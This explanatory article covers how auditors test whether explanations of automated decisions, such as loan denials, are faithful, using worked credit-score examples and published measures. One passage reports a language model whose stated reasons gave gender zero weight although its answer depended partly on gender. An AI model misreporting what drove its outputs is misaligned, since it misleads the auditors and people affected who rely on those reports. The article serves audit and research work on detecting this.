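# Explanation-sensitivity checks as audit evidence for automated decision models

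## What an explanation-sensitivity check is

An explanation-sensitivity check tests the explanation that accompanies an automated decision. The tester alters the inputs listed as reasons in the explanation, runs the model again and observes whether the output changes. Many of the models that score loan applicants, flag patients at risk or sort documents are too complicated for anyone to read the reasons for a decision from the formula, so they need a separate explanation, and someone has to check whether it is right. If the output stays the same, an auditor often cannot conclude that the explanation was false.

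In an invented example, a bank uses a model to decide whether to give a woman a loan. The model has three inputs: the share of her available credit she uses (80%), her late payments over the past two years (three) and her annual income ($50,000). It gives her a risk score of 68 points, and the bank denies her the loan because it denies anyone who scores above 45. A second program then highlights two inputs as the reasons for the denial, her credit use and her late payments. An auditor sets both highlighted inputs to the average among the bank's applicants (30% and half a late payment), leaves her income unchanged and runs the model again. The score drops to 28, so the bank would have approved the altered application. In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) describe the expectation behind such a test, for both a loan applicant and a heart patient, that someone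 who acts on the listed features should get a different output.

If the auditor had altered only the late payments, the score would have fallen by 15 points, from 68 to 53, but the bank would still have denied the loan. The model returns the score, and the bank makes its decision by comparing that score with a cutoff. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) uses the same setup, in which credit is denied whenever the predicted probability of default exceeds a threshold. A null result is an output that does not change, or changes by less than a stated amount, after the alteration. One alteration can therefore give a null result on the decision but not on the score, so a report of "no change" is of little use unless the auditor says which output it refers to.

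### What the explanation consists of

The model starts each applicant at 20 points, adds half a point for each percent of credit in use and 6 points for each late payment, and subtracts a fifth of a point for each thousand dollars of income. An average applicant, who earns $60,000, scores 26. The denied applicant scores 42 points more. Because the score is a sum of separate terms, one for each input, those 42 points can be divided exactly among the inputs.

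| Input | Denied applicant | Average applicant | Points per unit | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit in use (%) | 80 | 30 | 0.5 | 25 |
| Late payments | 3 | 0.5 | 6 | 15 |
| Income ($ thousands) | 50 | 60 | −0.2 | 2 |

The last column is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a number for how much it contributed to this output. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that several popular explanation methods share an additive form, in which a base value plus the contributions approximates the model's output. Here the sum is exact: 26 + 25 + 15 + 2 = 68.

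In most models, the effect of one input can depend on the others. Suppose a different model imposes a 30-point penalty on people who have both high credit use and late payments, and no penalty on people with only one of the two. If the denied applicant's values replace the average applicant's one at a time, whichever of these two inputs changes second receives all 30 points. Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee took from game theory, average over all the orders, so each input receives 15. But an auditor who then resets either input to its average removes all 30 points. The attribution of 15 is an input's share of the penalty, and it need not predict how far the score will fall when that input is reset.

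LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, produces the same kind of list in a different way. It makes many altered copies of the case, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. The formula's weights are the explanation. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that if the model is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Both methods are still widely used. *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, a review of medical applications by Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues (2026), lists LIME and SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's version of Shapley values, among the common methods.

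The loan applicant received a selected rationale, which is a set of inputs identified as important, without any numbers attached. Shanklin and colleagues note that the usual way to produce one is to keep the few inputs with the highest attributions. That is why hers included credit use and late payments but not income. In text, a rationale is a set of words or sentences. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, describe systems in which one component extracts these snippets and a second makes the prediction from them alone, so the rationale is itself a step in the decision. The loan explanation is post-hoc, the more common kind, because a separate procedure produced it after the decision.

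Written reasons add one more step. In the credit-risk system of *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), a language model turns a list of computed drivers of the score into prose. The paper proposes an automatic audit of that prose: every feature it names must be on the list, each must push the risk in the stated direction, and the top driver should appear. Because the audit doesn't rerun the scoring model, the prose could pass even if the list misdescribes the model. An explanation-sensitivity check is one way to look for that error.

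### Faithfulness and plausibility

The check tests for faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes how the model behaves on a given input. Plausibility is the degree to which the explanation convinces a human reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist that evaluations distinguish the two. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge relies on a wrong account of the model's reasoning.

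An explanation can match human judgment more closely than another yet be worse at identifying the words that affect a model's output. DeYoung and colleagues used several methods to rank the words in movie reviews by their importance to a classifier. The ranking by attention, the model's internal weighting of words, agreed better with the passages that human annotators had marked than the ranking by LIME did (0.417 against 0.280, with random rankings scoring 0.259). But deleting the top-ranked words reduced the model's probability for its original answer more under LIME's ranking, by 0.187 on average, against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random words.

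Measuring whether people work better with an explanation doesn't test its faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon get better at spotting the model's mistakes, even though the highlights would not reflect how it reached its answers. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality. Altering the inputs avoids that judgement because the evidence comes from the model's own output.

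The check covers only the inputs that somebody alters. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a case in which the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro read that Helen had failed the math questions in a job interview and John had excelled, and answered that John was good at math. The answer depended partly on gender, but the model's report of its reasons gave gender an importance of zero. An auditor who altered only the inputs that the report highlighted would not have tested gender, the input most worth testing.

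Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simpler than the model loses information, so the two will always diverge on some input. They prefer to ask on which models, tasks and inputs an explanation method is faithful enough to use. A failed check on one loan application is therefore stronger evidence about the explanation for that application than about the method in general.

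### Four meanings of "unused"

After a null result, an auditor may write that the model "did not use" the explanation, or that the explanation is "unused". Either wording can mean any of four claims, which need different evidence.

It may mean that the model does not depend on the highlighted input for any applicant. In the loan formula, that input would have a weight of zero. One application cannot establish this, so the auditor would have to vary the input across many applicants and many combinations of the other inputs, or read the formula. Refuting it takes less work, because one applicant whose score changes with the input is enough.

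A null result may also mean that the model does not depend on the input in this case. For example, a model might count late payments only for people with more than two years of credit history. An applicant with one year of history would get the same score regardless of late payments, although late payments could decide the outcome for other applicants. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features important to a model overall may be unimportant locally, and the reverse. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) uses bicycles as an example. Wheels and handlebars distinguish bicycles from other objects on average, but if something hides them in a photograph, a correct classification must rest on something else, perhaps the cyclist. A check on a single decision most directly tests this local dependence. Even here, a null result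 needs careful interpretation, because a second input may be enough to keep the output the same without the first.

The phrase can also mean that the explanation's text played no part in producing the decision. This is true of every post-hoc explanation by construction, so no experiment is needed to show it. The bank's model had returned 68 before the second program named any reasons, and it would have returned 68 even if that program had crashed. This is not a defect, since an accident report also plays no part in the accident, and investigators judge it by whether it gets the causes right. Systems that predict from extracted snippets alone are different, because the deciding component receives only the rationale.

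Last, a human decision-maker may have ignored the explanation. At many institutions, a loan officer or doctor reviews the score before the final decision, and that person may never have opened the explanation, or may have read it and disagreed. Rerunning the model cannot reveal this, because the rerun doesn't involve the officer. The evidence would have to come from the officers, for instance through a trial in which only some of them see explanations. Shanklin and colleagues set human intervention aside and analyse denials that the model and its threshold make alone. An auditor can do the same, provided the report does not make claims about what loan officers did.

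### Where the check comes from

Tests of this kind began with image classifiers. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of the correct label dropped sharply and "tennis ball", for the ball in the same picture, became the most probable label. Bach and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, flipped individual pixels of handwritten digits. After they flipped the pixels the explanation had marked as evidence against an 8, the classifier took some 3s for 8s. Samek and colleagues extended this to colour photographs by overwriting small blocks with random values, most relevant block first, and compared the result with overwriting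 blocks in random order. On one of three image collections, one type of explanation did worse than the random order. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text by deleting words and searching for the smallest set whose removal changes the decision.

ERASER then turned erasure into a benchmark, with seven text datasets in which people had marked the supporting passages. It measures faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those words remain. DeYoung and colleagues wrote that a low comprehensiveness score suggests the rationale did not influence the prediction. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) still draws that inference, treating a small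 response as a sign that the explanation highlights features the model does not rely on, though it adds that a very confident model barely responds even to the loss of important features. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses a version of the measures, but counts changed predictions instead of falls in probability.

### Who runs it, and with what access

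Developers run these checks while choosing an explanation method, with full access to the model's weights, training data and code. Internal validators work for the same institution and review models before and during use. For large US banks, the relevant guidance is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators in April to replace guidance from 2011. It covers validation, monitoring and vendors' models, but the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the three agencies, said that the guidance sets no enforceable standards, according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). The guidance also excludes generative AI, according to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, by the consultancy Patomak. It therefore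 applies to a conventional scoring model but not to a language model that writes up the reasons for its scores.

Outside auditors usually have less access to a model than internal teams do. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish three kinds of access. Black-box access lets an auditor submit inputs and observe outputs, white-box access covers the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers documentation, data and development records. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) finds that internal teams may have white-box access, while external researchers can often only query the model.

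The basic check requires only queries, the original inputs and the explanation. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access, and notes that they can ask an AI system the same question as often as they like. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) relied mainly on access to predictions when it tested whether an audit could find flaws planted in medical models. Some measurements require more access. The validation protocol in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) covers both an open and a closed decision model, and its only item that requires access to the internals is measuring the fidelity of explanations. White-box access also helps after a null result, because a validator can look up whether an input's weight is zero, while an outsider has to keep querying.

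An auditor with query access may see the model's score or only "approved" or "denied", depending on the system. If the loan auditor sees only the decision, resetting the late payments to their average appears to have no effect. A validator inside the bank who runs the same test on the same model sees the score fall by 15 points.

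## Stating the claim to be tested

The bank's explanation for the denial lists two inputs, credit use and late payments. The list can't be right or wrong until someone decides what it means. It could mean that the woman's score would have been lower without those two values, or that those two values would have produced a high score whatever her income. One of these claims can be true of a model while the other is false, so the auditor has to choose which to test before changing any inputs.

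Most published tests address one of four claims, each with its own formula. In the formulas below, x is the original case, s(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, and R is the set of inputs the explanation highlights.

### Four claims and their formulas

The simplest claim is that the output depends on the highlighted inputs. Comprehensiveness tests it by removing them:

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

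A large fall in the model's confidence when the highlighted words are removed supports the claim. In the original version of this measure, called comprehensiveness, by DeYoung and colleagues, a negative result means that confidence rose, which counts against the explanation. Subhash and colleagues write the formula with an absolute value, so a 10-point rise gives the same result as a 10-point fall. An auditor who reports a comprehensiveness of 10 therefore needs to say which version they used.

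A different claim is that the highlighted inputs are enough to sustain the output. Sufficiency tests it by keeping them and removing everything else:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

The name "sufficiency" is confusing because a low value supports the claim. Subhash and colleagues use comprehensiveness to check for false positives, which are listed inputs that don't matter, and sufficiency to check for false negatives, which are inputs that matter but aren't listed.

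Both formulas need a list of highlighted inputs. If the explanation instead gives every input a score, the tester has to decide how many of the top-ranked inputs count as highlighted. DeYoung and colleagues set that number to the average length of the passages that people had marked in each dataset. They also averaged the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

Attribution values permit a more demanding claim, that they predict the size of score changes. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the error in those predictions and call it infidelity:

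infidelity = average of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]²

Here I is the amount the tester subtracts from each input, and φ is the list of attributions. Multiplying each attribution by the change in its input and adding the results gives φ·I, the predicted fall in the score. The inner bracket is the observed fall. An infidelity of zero means every prediction was exact. The tester chooses which changes to average over, for example resetting all the inputs to a reference value, resetting only some of them, or adding random noise to the reference. A catalogue of explanation measures from the German research centre DFKI lists several related measures. Some use a correlation instead of the squared error, and others check only that the attributions add up to the difference in score between the case and the reference.

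The remaining claim is that altering inputs outside the highlighted set leaves the output alone. Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022), in *OpenXAI*, test it with the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). They pair it with the prediction gap on important features (PGI), which is another test of dependence:

PGI = average of | s(x) − s(x′) |, where x′ is x with small random noise on the k top-ranked inputs

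PGU = average of | s(x) − s(x′) |, where x′ is x with the same noise on all the other inputs

A high PGI and a low PGU support the explanation. Agarwal and colleagues compute both for every possible k and report the area under the resulting curve.

### The measures applied to one model

Suppose the bank adopts a new model in which late payments count only in combination with credit use. To keep the arithmetic short, put each input on a scale where 0 is the average applicant's value and 1 is the denied applicant's value. The risk score is then

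s = 10 + 4 × credit use + 26 × credit use × late payments + 20 × income

The average applicant scores 10 and the denied applicant scores 60.

Two standard methods explain this score differently. Occlusion resets one input at a time to its average and records how far the score falls, which gives 30 for credit use, 26 for late payments and 20 for income. Shapley values split the shared 26 points evenly, which gives 17, 13 and 20 for the same inputs. If only the top input is reported, it is credit use under occlusion and income under Shapley.

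Resetting credit use lowers the score from 60 to 30, because the combined term disappears too. Resetting income lowers it only to 40. The occlusion explanation therefore does better on comprehensiveness, with a fall of 30 points against 20. But if the tester keeps only credit use and resets the rest, the score falls to 14, while keeping only income leaves it at 30. The Shapley explanation therefore does better on sufficiency, with a fall of 30 points against 46. Credit use has most of its effect jointly with late payments, so removing it lowers the score a lot, but it adds few points on its own.

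| Measure | Better when | Occlusion (credit use) | Shapley (income) | Better explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | high | 30 | 20 | Occlusion |
| Sufficiency | low | 46 | 30 | Shapley |
| Infidelity, resetting one input at a time | low | 0 | 113 | Occlusion |
| Infidelity, resetting all inputs together | low | 676 | 0 | Shapley |
| PGI, one top input | high | 2.4 | 1.6 | Occlusion |
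| PGU, one top input | low | 2.6 | 3.2 | Occlusion |

The infidelity rows use all three attributions. When the tester resets one input at a time, occlusion is exact by construction, while the Shapley values miss by 13, 13 and 0 points, a mean squared error of 113. When the tester resets all the inputs together, the score falls by 50. The Shapley values add up to 50, but the occlusion values add up to 76, an error of 26 points. Which method has the lower infidelity therefore depends on which changes the tester makes. Yeh and colleagues proved more generally that occlusion is the best possible explanation by this measure when single inputs are set to zero, Shapley values are best under a particular weighting over groups of inputs, and the gradient (the slope of the score in each input) is best for tiny changes to single inputs.

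The effects of this model's inputs aren't additive, so no three numbers could get zero on both infidelity rows. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes reporting a fidelity score next to a second number that shows how well the best additive explanation could have done. A reader can then tell whether a poor score comes from a poor explanation or from a model that no additive explanation would fit.

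The last two rows use noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, which corresponds to 5 percentage points of credit use, $1,000 of income and a quarter of a late payment. PGU and sufficiency both change the inputs that the explanation left out, but they give different results here. Sufficiency replaces those inputs with the average applicant's values, while PGU shifts them slightly around the woman's own.

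Neither explanation contains a mistake. Resetting credit use really does remove 30 points, and 17 really is its Shapley share.

### What the measures have in common

Shanklin and colleagues show that measures like these are versions of one calculation with three parts. The comparisons are the altered inputs that the tester compares with the original case. The assessment rule turns the scores before and after each alteration into a mark for or against the explanation. The aggregation combines the marks into one number, usually their mean. For infidelity, the comparisons are the chosen changes, the assessment rule is the squared prediction error with its sign reversed, and the aggregation is the mean.

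They rewrote eight published criteria in this form:

| Claim | Criterion | What the tester alters | What counts in favour | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attributions match score changes | Infidelity | Any declared set of changes | Predicted fall close to observed fall | Mean |
| | Faithfulness correlation | Random groups of inputs, all of one size | Larger attribution totals go with larger falls | Correlation |
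| Output depends on the highlighted inputs | Comprehensiveness | Highlighted inputs removed | Score falls | One comparison |
| | Area over the perturbation curve | Top-ranked image regions replaced step by step | Score falls early | Mean over steps |
| | PGI | Noise on top-ranked inputs | Score moves in either direction | Mean |
| Highlighted inputs suffice, or the others don't matter | Sufficiency | Everything else removed | Score stays high | One comparison |
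| | Insertion | Top-ranked pixels restored to a blurred image | Score recovers early | Mean over steps |
| | PGU | Noise on all other inputs | Score barely moves | Mean |

To keep the three parts separate, the tester may not use the model's responses to choose the comparisons, and the assessment rule may use only the scores for the original and altered inputs. A rewritten criterion must also rank every pair of explanations in the same order as the original criterion. The framework does not cover tests that retrain the model after removing inputs.

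In the three-input example, comprehensiveness agreed with one version of infidelity. Shanklin and colleagues proved with a single example that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each reverse the others' rankings. Their model has four on/off inputs, and in the case being explained all four are on and the score is 20. Switching off one input lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the input. They compare three explanations, each highlighting its two highest-ranked inputs, and compute infidelity by switching off one input at a time.

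| Attributions | Highlighted inputs | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | First and second | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | Second and third | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | Third and fourth | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure. The model is also ordinary, since switching an input on never lowers its score. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

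### How often the measures disagree in practice

Experiments suggest that measures of faithfulness often disagree. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, ranking words by gradient beats ranking them by attention on comprehensiveness in all seven text datasets, but attention does better on sufficiency in five. The sufficiency gaps in those five are only 0.009 to 0.015, so some of these reversals could be noise. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* ranked four explanation methods by a new fidelity measure and compared the order with the orders older measures gave. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, averaged 0.43 with infidelity and 0.45 with faithfulness correlation. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compared two pass-or-fail tests of faithfulness for explanations that language models wrote on a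 set of commonsense questions. The tests disagreed on 48% of cases on average, ranging from 36% to 54% depending on the model.

The clearest case comes from credit data. Agarwal and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to home equity loan records and added small random noise to the inputs. Gradient explanations scored 0.076 on PGI, SHAP scored 0.045 and a random ranking scored 0.039, so SHAP was barely better than chance. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) fitted a linear model to records from the same source, but replaced the inputs with reference values one after another. In this test, a variant of SHAP was among the best methods and gradient explanations were barely better than chance.

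For a linear model, the gradient correctly describes the effect of small changes, so an error in the explanation can't account for its poor result. In the bank's first formula, for example, the slope for income is −0.2 points per thousand dollars, because earning more lowers the risk score. But the woman earns less than average, so her income contributes +2 points compared with the average applicant. Both numbers are correct, but a tester who resets her income to the average sees the score fall, and would count that fall against an explanation that gives income a negative number. Iselborn and colleagues correct for this by multiplying each score change by the sign of the attribution and the sign of the alteration.

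### Incomplete requirement or unreliable measures

Shanklin and colleagues consider three sources for such disagreement. Researchers may hold rival ideas of faithfulness. Some, for instance, may require the model's internal computation to run through the explanation. Researchers may also share one idea but fill in its details differently, or agree on exactly what to measure but use procedures with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight criteria differ mainly in the details. All eight judge an explanation by the model's scores on the original and altered inputs, but they differ in which alterations they use, which response they count as favourable and how they combine the results. Because each formula defines a different quantity, perfect measurement would not make the criteria agree.

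The same conclusion follows without the eight criteria. A faithful explanation is an accurate one, and only a definite claim can be accurate. A list of inputs or a row of attributions doesn't specify what it claims, so the requirement that it be faithful is incomplete until someone states the claim. Similarly, a rule that world maps must be accurate is incomplete until it specifies whether they should preserve areas or angles, because no flat map preserves both.

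This second argument is stronger. Shanklin and colleagues find agreement among the eight criteria partly because their framework includes only tests that compare scores on different inputs. Their table omits the view that faithfulness concerns the model's internal workings.

Others blame the measures. Shanklin and colleagues quote a 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, which concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". In *DocXEval*, Saifullah, Dembinsky and colleagues (2026) ran 13 explanation methods and 17 measures on models that read documents. They found moderate to strong agreement among several faithfulness measures, but judged two others, infidelity and monotonicity, unreliable.

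The agreement that Saifullah and colleagues found is compatible with the incomplete-requirement view. When a score is a plain sum of terms, as in the bank's first formula, comprehensiveness and sufficiency always add up to the same total (42 points for the denied applicant), so a list that does better on one must do better on the other. Measures of different claims will tend to agree where inputs interact weakly and diverge where they interact strongly. The study also tested only the version of infidelity that resets inputs to a noisy reference, so its verdict may not apply to other versions.

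Some measures do have a reliability problem, which more data can reduce. Infidelity is an average over random changes, so two calculations with the same settings can give different values. In their timing comparison on images of skin lesions, Iselborn and colleagues used 640 model runs for infidelity and 40 for their own measure, which has no random element. More model runs would steady an infidelity estimate, but they would not improve the gradient's result in a test that resets inputs to reference values, because that test addresses a different claim. An auditor can tell the two problems apart by repeating each measure with the same settings. Results that vary between repeats show a measurement problem, while two measures that each give steady results and still disagree are testing different claims.

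Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, would set the dispute aside. They think what matters is whether an explanation improves somebody's decisions, and they regard faithfulness as a stand-in for that. They cite an analysis of 370 studies of people making decisions with AI help, in which adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Their test suits a hospital choosing whether to show explanations to its doctors. It is less useful to an auditor who must establish whether the reason given to a loan applicant was accurate, because an accurate reason may not change anyone's decision.

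### What the auditor records

Before running the check, the auditor should write down the claim they take from the explanation, the alternative values it covers, and how strictly it must hold. These choices roughly match the framework's assessment rule, comparisons and aggregation.

The wording of an explanation often narrows down which claim to test. "Denied because of her credit use" reads most naturally as a claim of dependence, whereas "her credit use alone was enough for a denial" is a claim of sufficiency. A bare list of factors could mean either, so the auditor should ask the people who issue it what they mean, or test both readings and report both results.

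The alternative values need the same care, because changing them alone reversed the infidelity verdict in the three-input example. Resetting credit use to the average applicant's value tests a different claim from resetting it to the value of someone who was only just approved, and adding small noise to the applicant's own values tests a third. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the value of someone only just approved suits US credit denials better than the average.

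A claim's strictness depends on how large a change must be to count and in what share of comparisons it must appear. Suppose the auditor replaces the woman's credit use with that of each of 100 approved applicants in turn, and the score falls by 15 points on average. It may have fallen by 15 points every time, or by 30 points for half of the replacements and not at all for the rest. The claim that the score falls by 15 points on average is true in both cases, but the claim that it falls every time is true only in the first. The strictest form of sufficiency requires the decision to stay the same whatever values the other inputs take, which is the idea behind a sufficient reason.

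For the bank's new model, a complete claim of dependence would be "Resetting credit use from 80% to 30%, with late payments and income as submitted, lowers the risk score by at least 10 points." The score falls by 30 points, so this claim holds. A complete claim of sufficiency would be "With credit use as submitted and late payments and income at their averages, the score stays within 10 points of 60." The score drops to 14, so this claim fails. An auditor who chose between these claims after seeing the results could report whichever verdict the bank preferred.

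## Choosing how to alter the inputs

A scoring model requires a number in every field, so an auditor who wants to know whether income mattered has to replace it with another value rather than remove it. Different replacements can lead to opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

### One record, three results

Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a set of small decision trees. Each tree adds points when a value falls on one side of a cutoff, called a split. Everyone starts at 20 points. Income below $30,000 adds 12 points, and income between $30,000 and $55,000 adds 6. Two or more late payments add 10. A debt-to-income ratio (yearly debt payments divided by yearly income) above 43% adds 20. The bank still denies anyone who scores above 45.

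The applicant earns $50,000 a year, has three late payments and pays $2,000 a month on her debts, so her debt-to-income ratio is 48%. She scores 56, and the bank denies her the loan. The explanation for the denial is her income, and an auditor tests this explanation with three removal methods.

| Removal method | Income | Ratio | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original record) | $50,000 | 48% | 56 | Denied |
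| Zero | $0 | 48% | 62 | Denied |
| Mean value | $60,000 | 48% | 50 | Denied |
| Realistic counterfactual | $60,000 | 40% | 30 | Approved |

Entering a zero tests what would happen if the applicant earned nothing, and the score goes up. Entering the mean income of $60,000 creates an impossible applicant, because the ratio stays at 48% when $2,000 a month is 40% of that income. Only the realistic counterfactual, which recalculates the ratio, describes a possible person.

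Even that result needs interpretation, because 6 of the 26 points by which the score falls come from the income field and 20 come from the ratio. All 26 points count if "income" in the explanation means what the woman earns, but only 6 count if it means the income field alone. In the second case, the impossible record in the mean-value row measures the field's contribution correctly. The auditor has to decide which meaning applies when writing down the claim.

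### What each removal method tests

Deletion suits text, where a tester can cut the highlighted words and check whether the model gives the same output without them. This takes one run. A cut can leave an ungrammatical sentence that the model handles badly, which produces a false change. It can also leave enough context for the model to fill the gap, which produces a false null. In a credit record, deletion leaves a blank, and the result depends on how the lender's software treats blanks. If the software fills them with a typical value, the auditor has unknowingly used the mean. If it handles blanks separately, the auditor has tested what happens to people who skip the question. Iselborn and colleagues avoided the problem in their home equity records by dropping the three fields with the most gaps, then every record that still had a gap. That left 8,290 records with 20 fields.

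Replacing an input with a zero, a black pixel or a mask marker also takes one run, but it tests the effect of removing the input only where zero means the input is absent. Setting late payments to zero improves a credit record, while setting income to zero damages it, so the same method can raise or lower the score. In standardised data, where developers have rescaled every field to average zero, a zero is the mean. Iselborn and colleagues standardised their credit records. An auditor who does the same should report replacement values in the original units.

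Replacing an input with its mean tests how much the applicant's difference from the average matters. This gives a false null for anyone already near the average, even if the model relies heavily on the input. The mean can also be a value that nobody has, like the half a late payment in the bank's first example. That did no harm in a formula that added 6 points per late payment, but tree software often places a split halfway between neighbouring values. A split between zero and one late payment would then fall at exactly 0.5, and the result would depend on which branch the software assigns to a value equal to the split.

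Drawing values from other applicants avoids this, because every value belongs to a real person. It tests how much the output depends on this applicant's value rather than another's. Each draw requires a run, but a few hundred runs of a scoring model take little compute. However, a value that is ordinary on its own may not fit the rest of the record. For example, a 22-year-old can be given 25 years of credit history, and the model's response to that combination may be a false change. Averaging can also produce a false null when some draws raise the score and others lower it.

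A conditional draw takes the replacement value only from applicants who resemble this one on all the other inputs. It tests whether the input adds anything to what the model could infer from the rest of the record. The auditor needs a large set of records and usually a second model to estimate which values are likely. Errors in that second model can cause false changes in the score, but the bigger danger is a false null, where the score stays the same even though the model uses the input. For example, if the bank's record contains both monthly debt payments and the debt-to-income ratio, together they fix the woman's income at $50,000. Every conditional draw then returns her own income, and her score stays at 56 however the model uses income.

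A realistic counterfactual tests what would have happened to a similar person who differed in the stated respect. Making one for a credit record takes someone who knows how the fields relate, while making one for an image usually takes a generator. *GANMEX* (2020) used a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network that produces realistic images, to make reference images. A generator may alter more than the tester intended and so cause a false change. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues object in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* that generative replacement gives up precise control over the alteration. A very cautious edit can instead leave the evidence in place and produce a false null.

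### Off-distribution inputs

Many of these false changes occur because the altered input is unlike any case in the training data. Training rewards a model for good outputs on cases like those in its data but does little to constrain its output on other cases, so that output can be arbitrary.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large the effect can be. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with the average colour, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New classifiers trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Much of the useful information had therefore survived the alteration, so the original classifier must have failed largely because it had not been trained on such images.

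The simplest remedy is to keep the altered case realistic. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) adapts the model instead. It fine-tunes a copy of the model (continues its training) on inputs with random parts removed, up to a fixed share of each input. It then tests an explanation on the copy by removing a random selection of the parts the explanation highlights, up to the same share. Because the copy was trained on gaps of this size, a gap alone should disturb it less. The gaps in training were random, so the copy can't have learned anything from the explanation being tested.

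Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by mixing increasing amounts of random noise into explanations from established techniques, so they knew in advance which explanations should rank highest. One image test used Grad-CAM, which highlights regions of a picture. On a scale where 1 is the correct order and −1 is its exact reverse, F-Fidelity scored 0.60 when the most important pixels were removed first. Plain removal scored −0.81, so it tended to rank the noisier explanations higher. On short sentences labelled by sentiment, plain removal gave the correct overall order without fine-tuning.

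Their experiments cover images, time series and text, but not tabular records. To use the method, an auditor must be able to fine-tune a copy of the model, and the result strictly applies only to that copy. The auditor could check how far the copy has drifted from the original by comparing their outputs on unaltered applications. The cap is also awkward for small records. With 20 fields and a cap of 10%, the auditor could alter only two fields at once, and some groups of related fields are larger than that.

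### Removal followed by retraining

Hooker and colleagues responded to the same problem with ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". In every training and test image, they replaced the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest with the average colour. They then trained new models from scratch on the altered images and measured their accuracy. If accuracy falls more than it does after removing random pixels, the explanation method has found informative pixels. They made 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each.

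An ordinary check tests whether the existing model depended on an input. Because ROAR retrains the model, it instead tests whether a new model could perform well without that input. *GANMEX* makes a similar point, that ROAR indicates the key features of the dataset more than the behaviour of one particular model.

An artificial dataset in Hooker and colleagues' paper illustrates the difference. It has 16 inputs that all contain the same random noise, but only four carry information about the answer. When the 12 uninformative inputs were removed first, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly without retraining. With retraining, accuracy held until the informative inputs began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining gave the wrong result. But their formula implies that the original model gave weight to the uninformative inputs, because it could use them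 to cancel the shared noise (statisticians call such inputs suppressor variables). The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the original model depended on these inputs, while the test with retraining correctly showed that a retrained model could do without them.

Redundant inputs cause false null results under ROAR, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a bank's model may rely entirely on one of two near-identical fields. If the tester removes that field and retrains, the new model can learn to use the other one, and accuracy doesn't fall.

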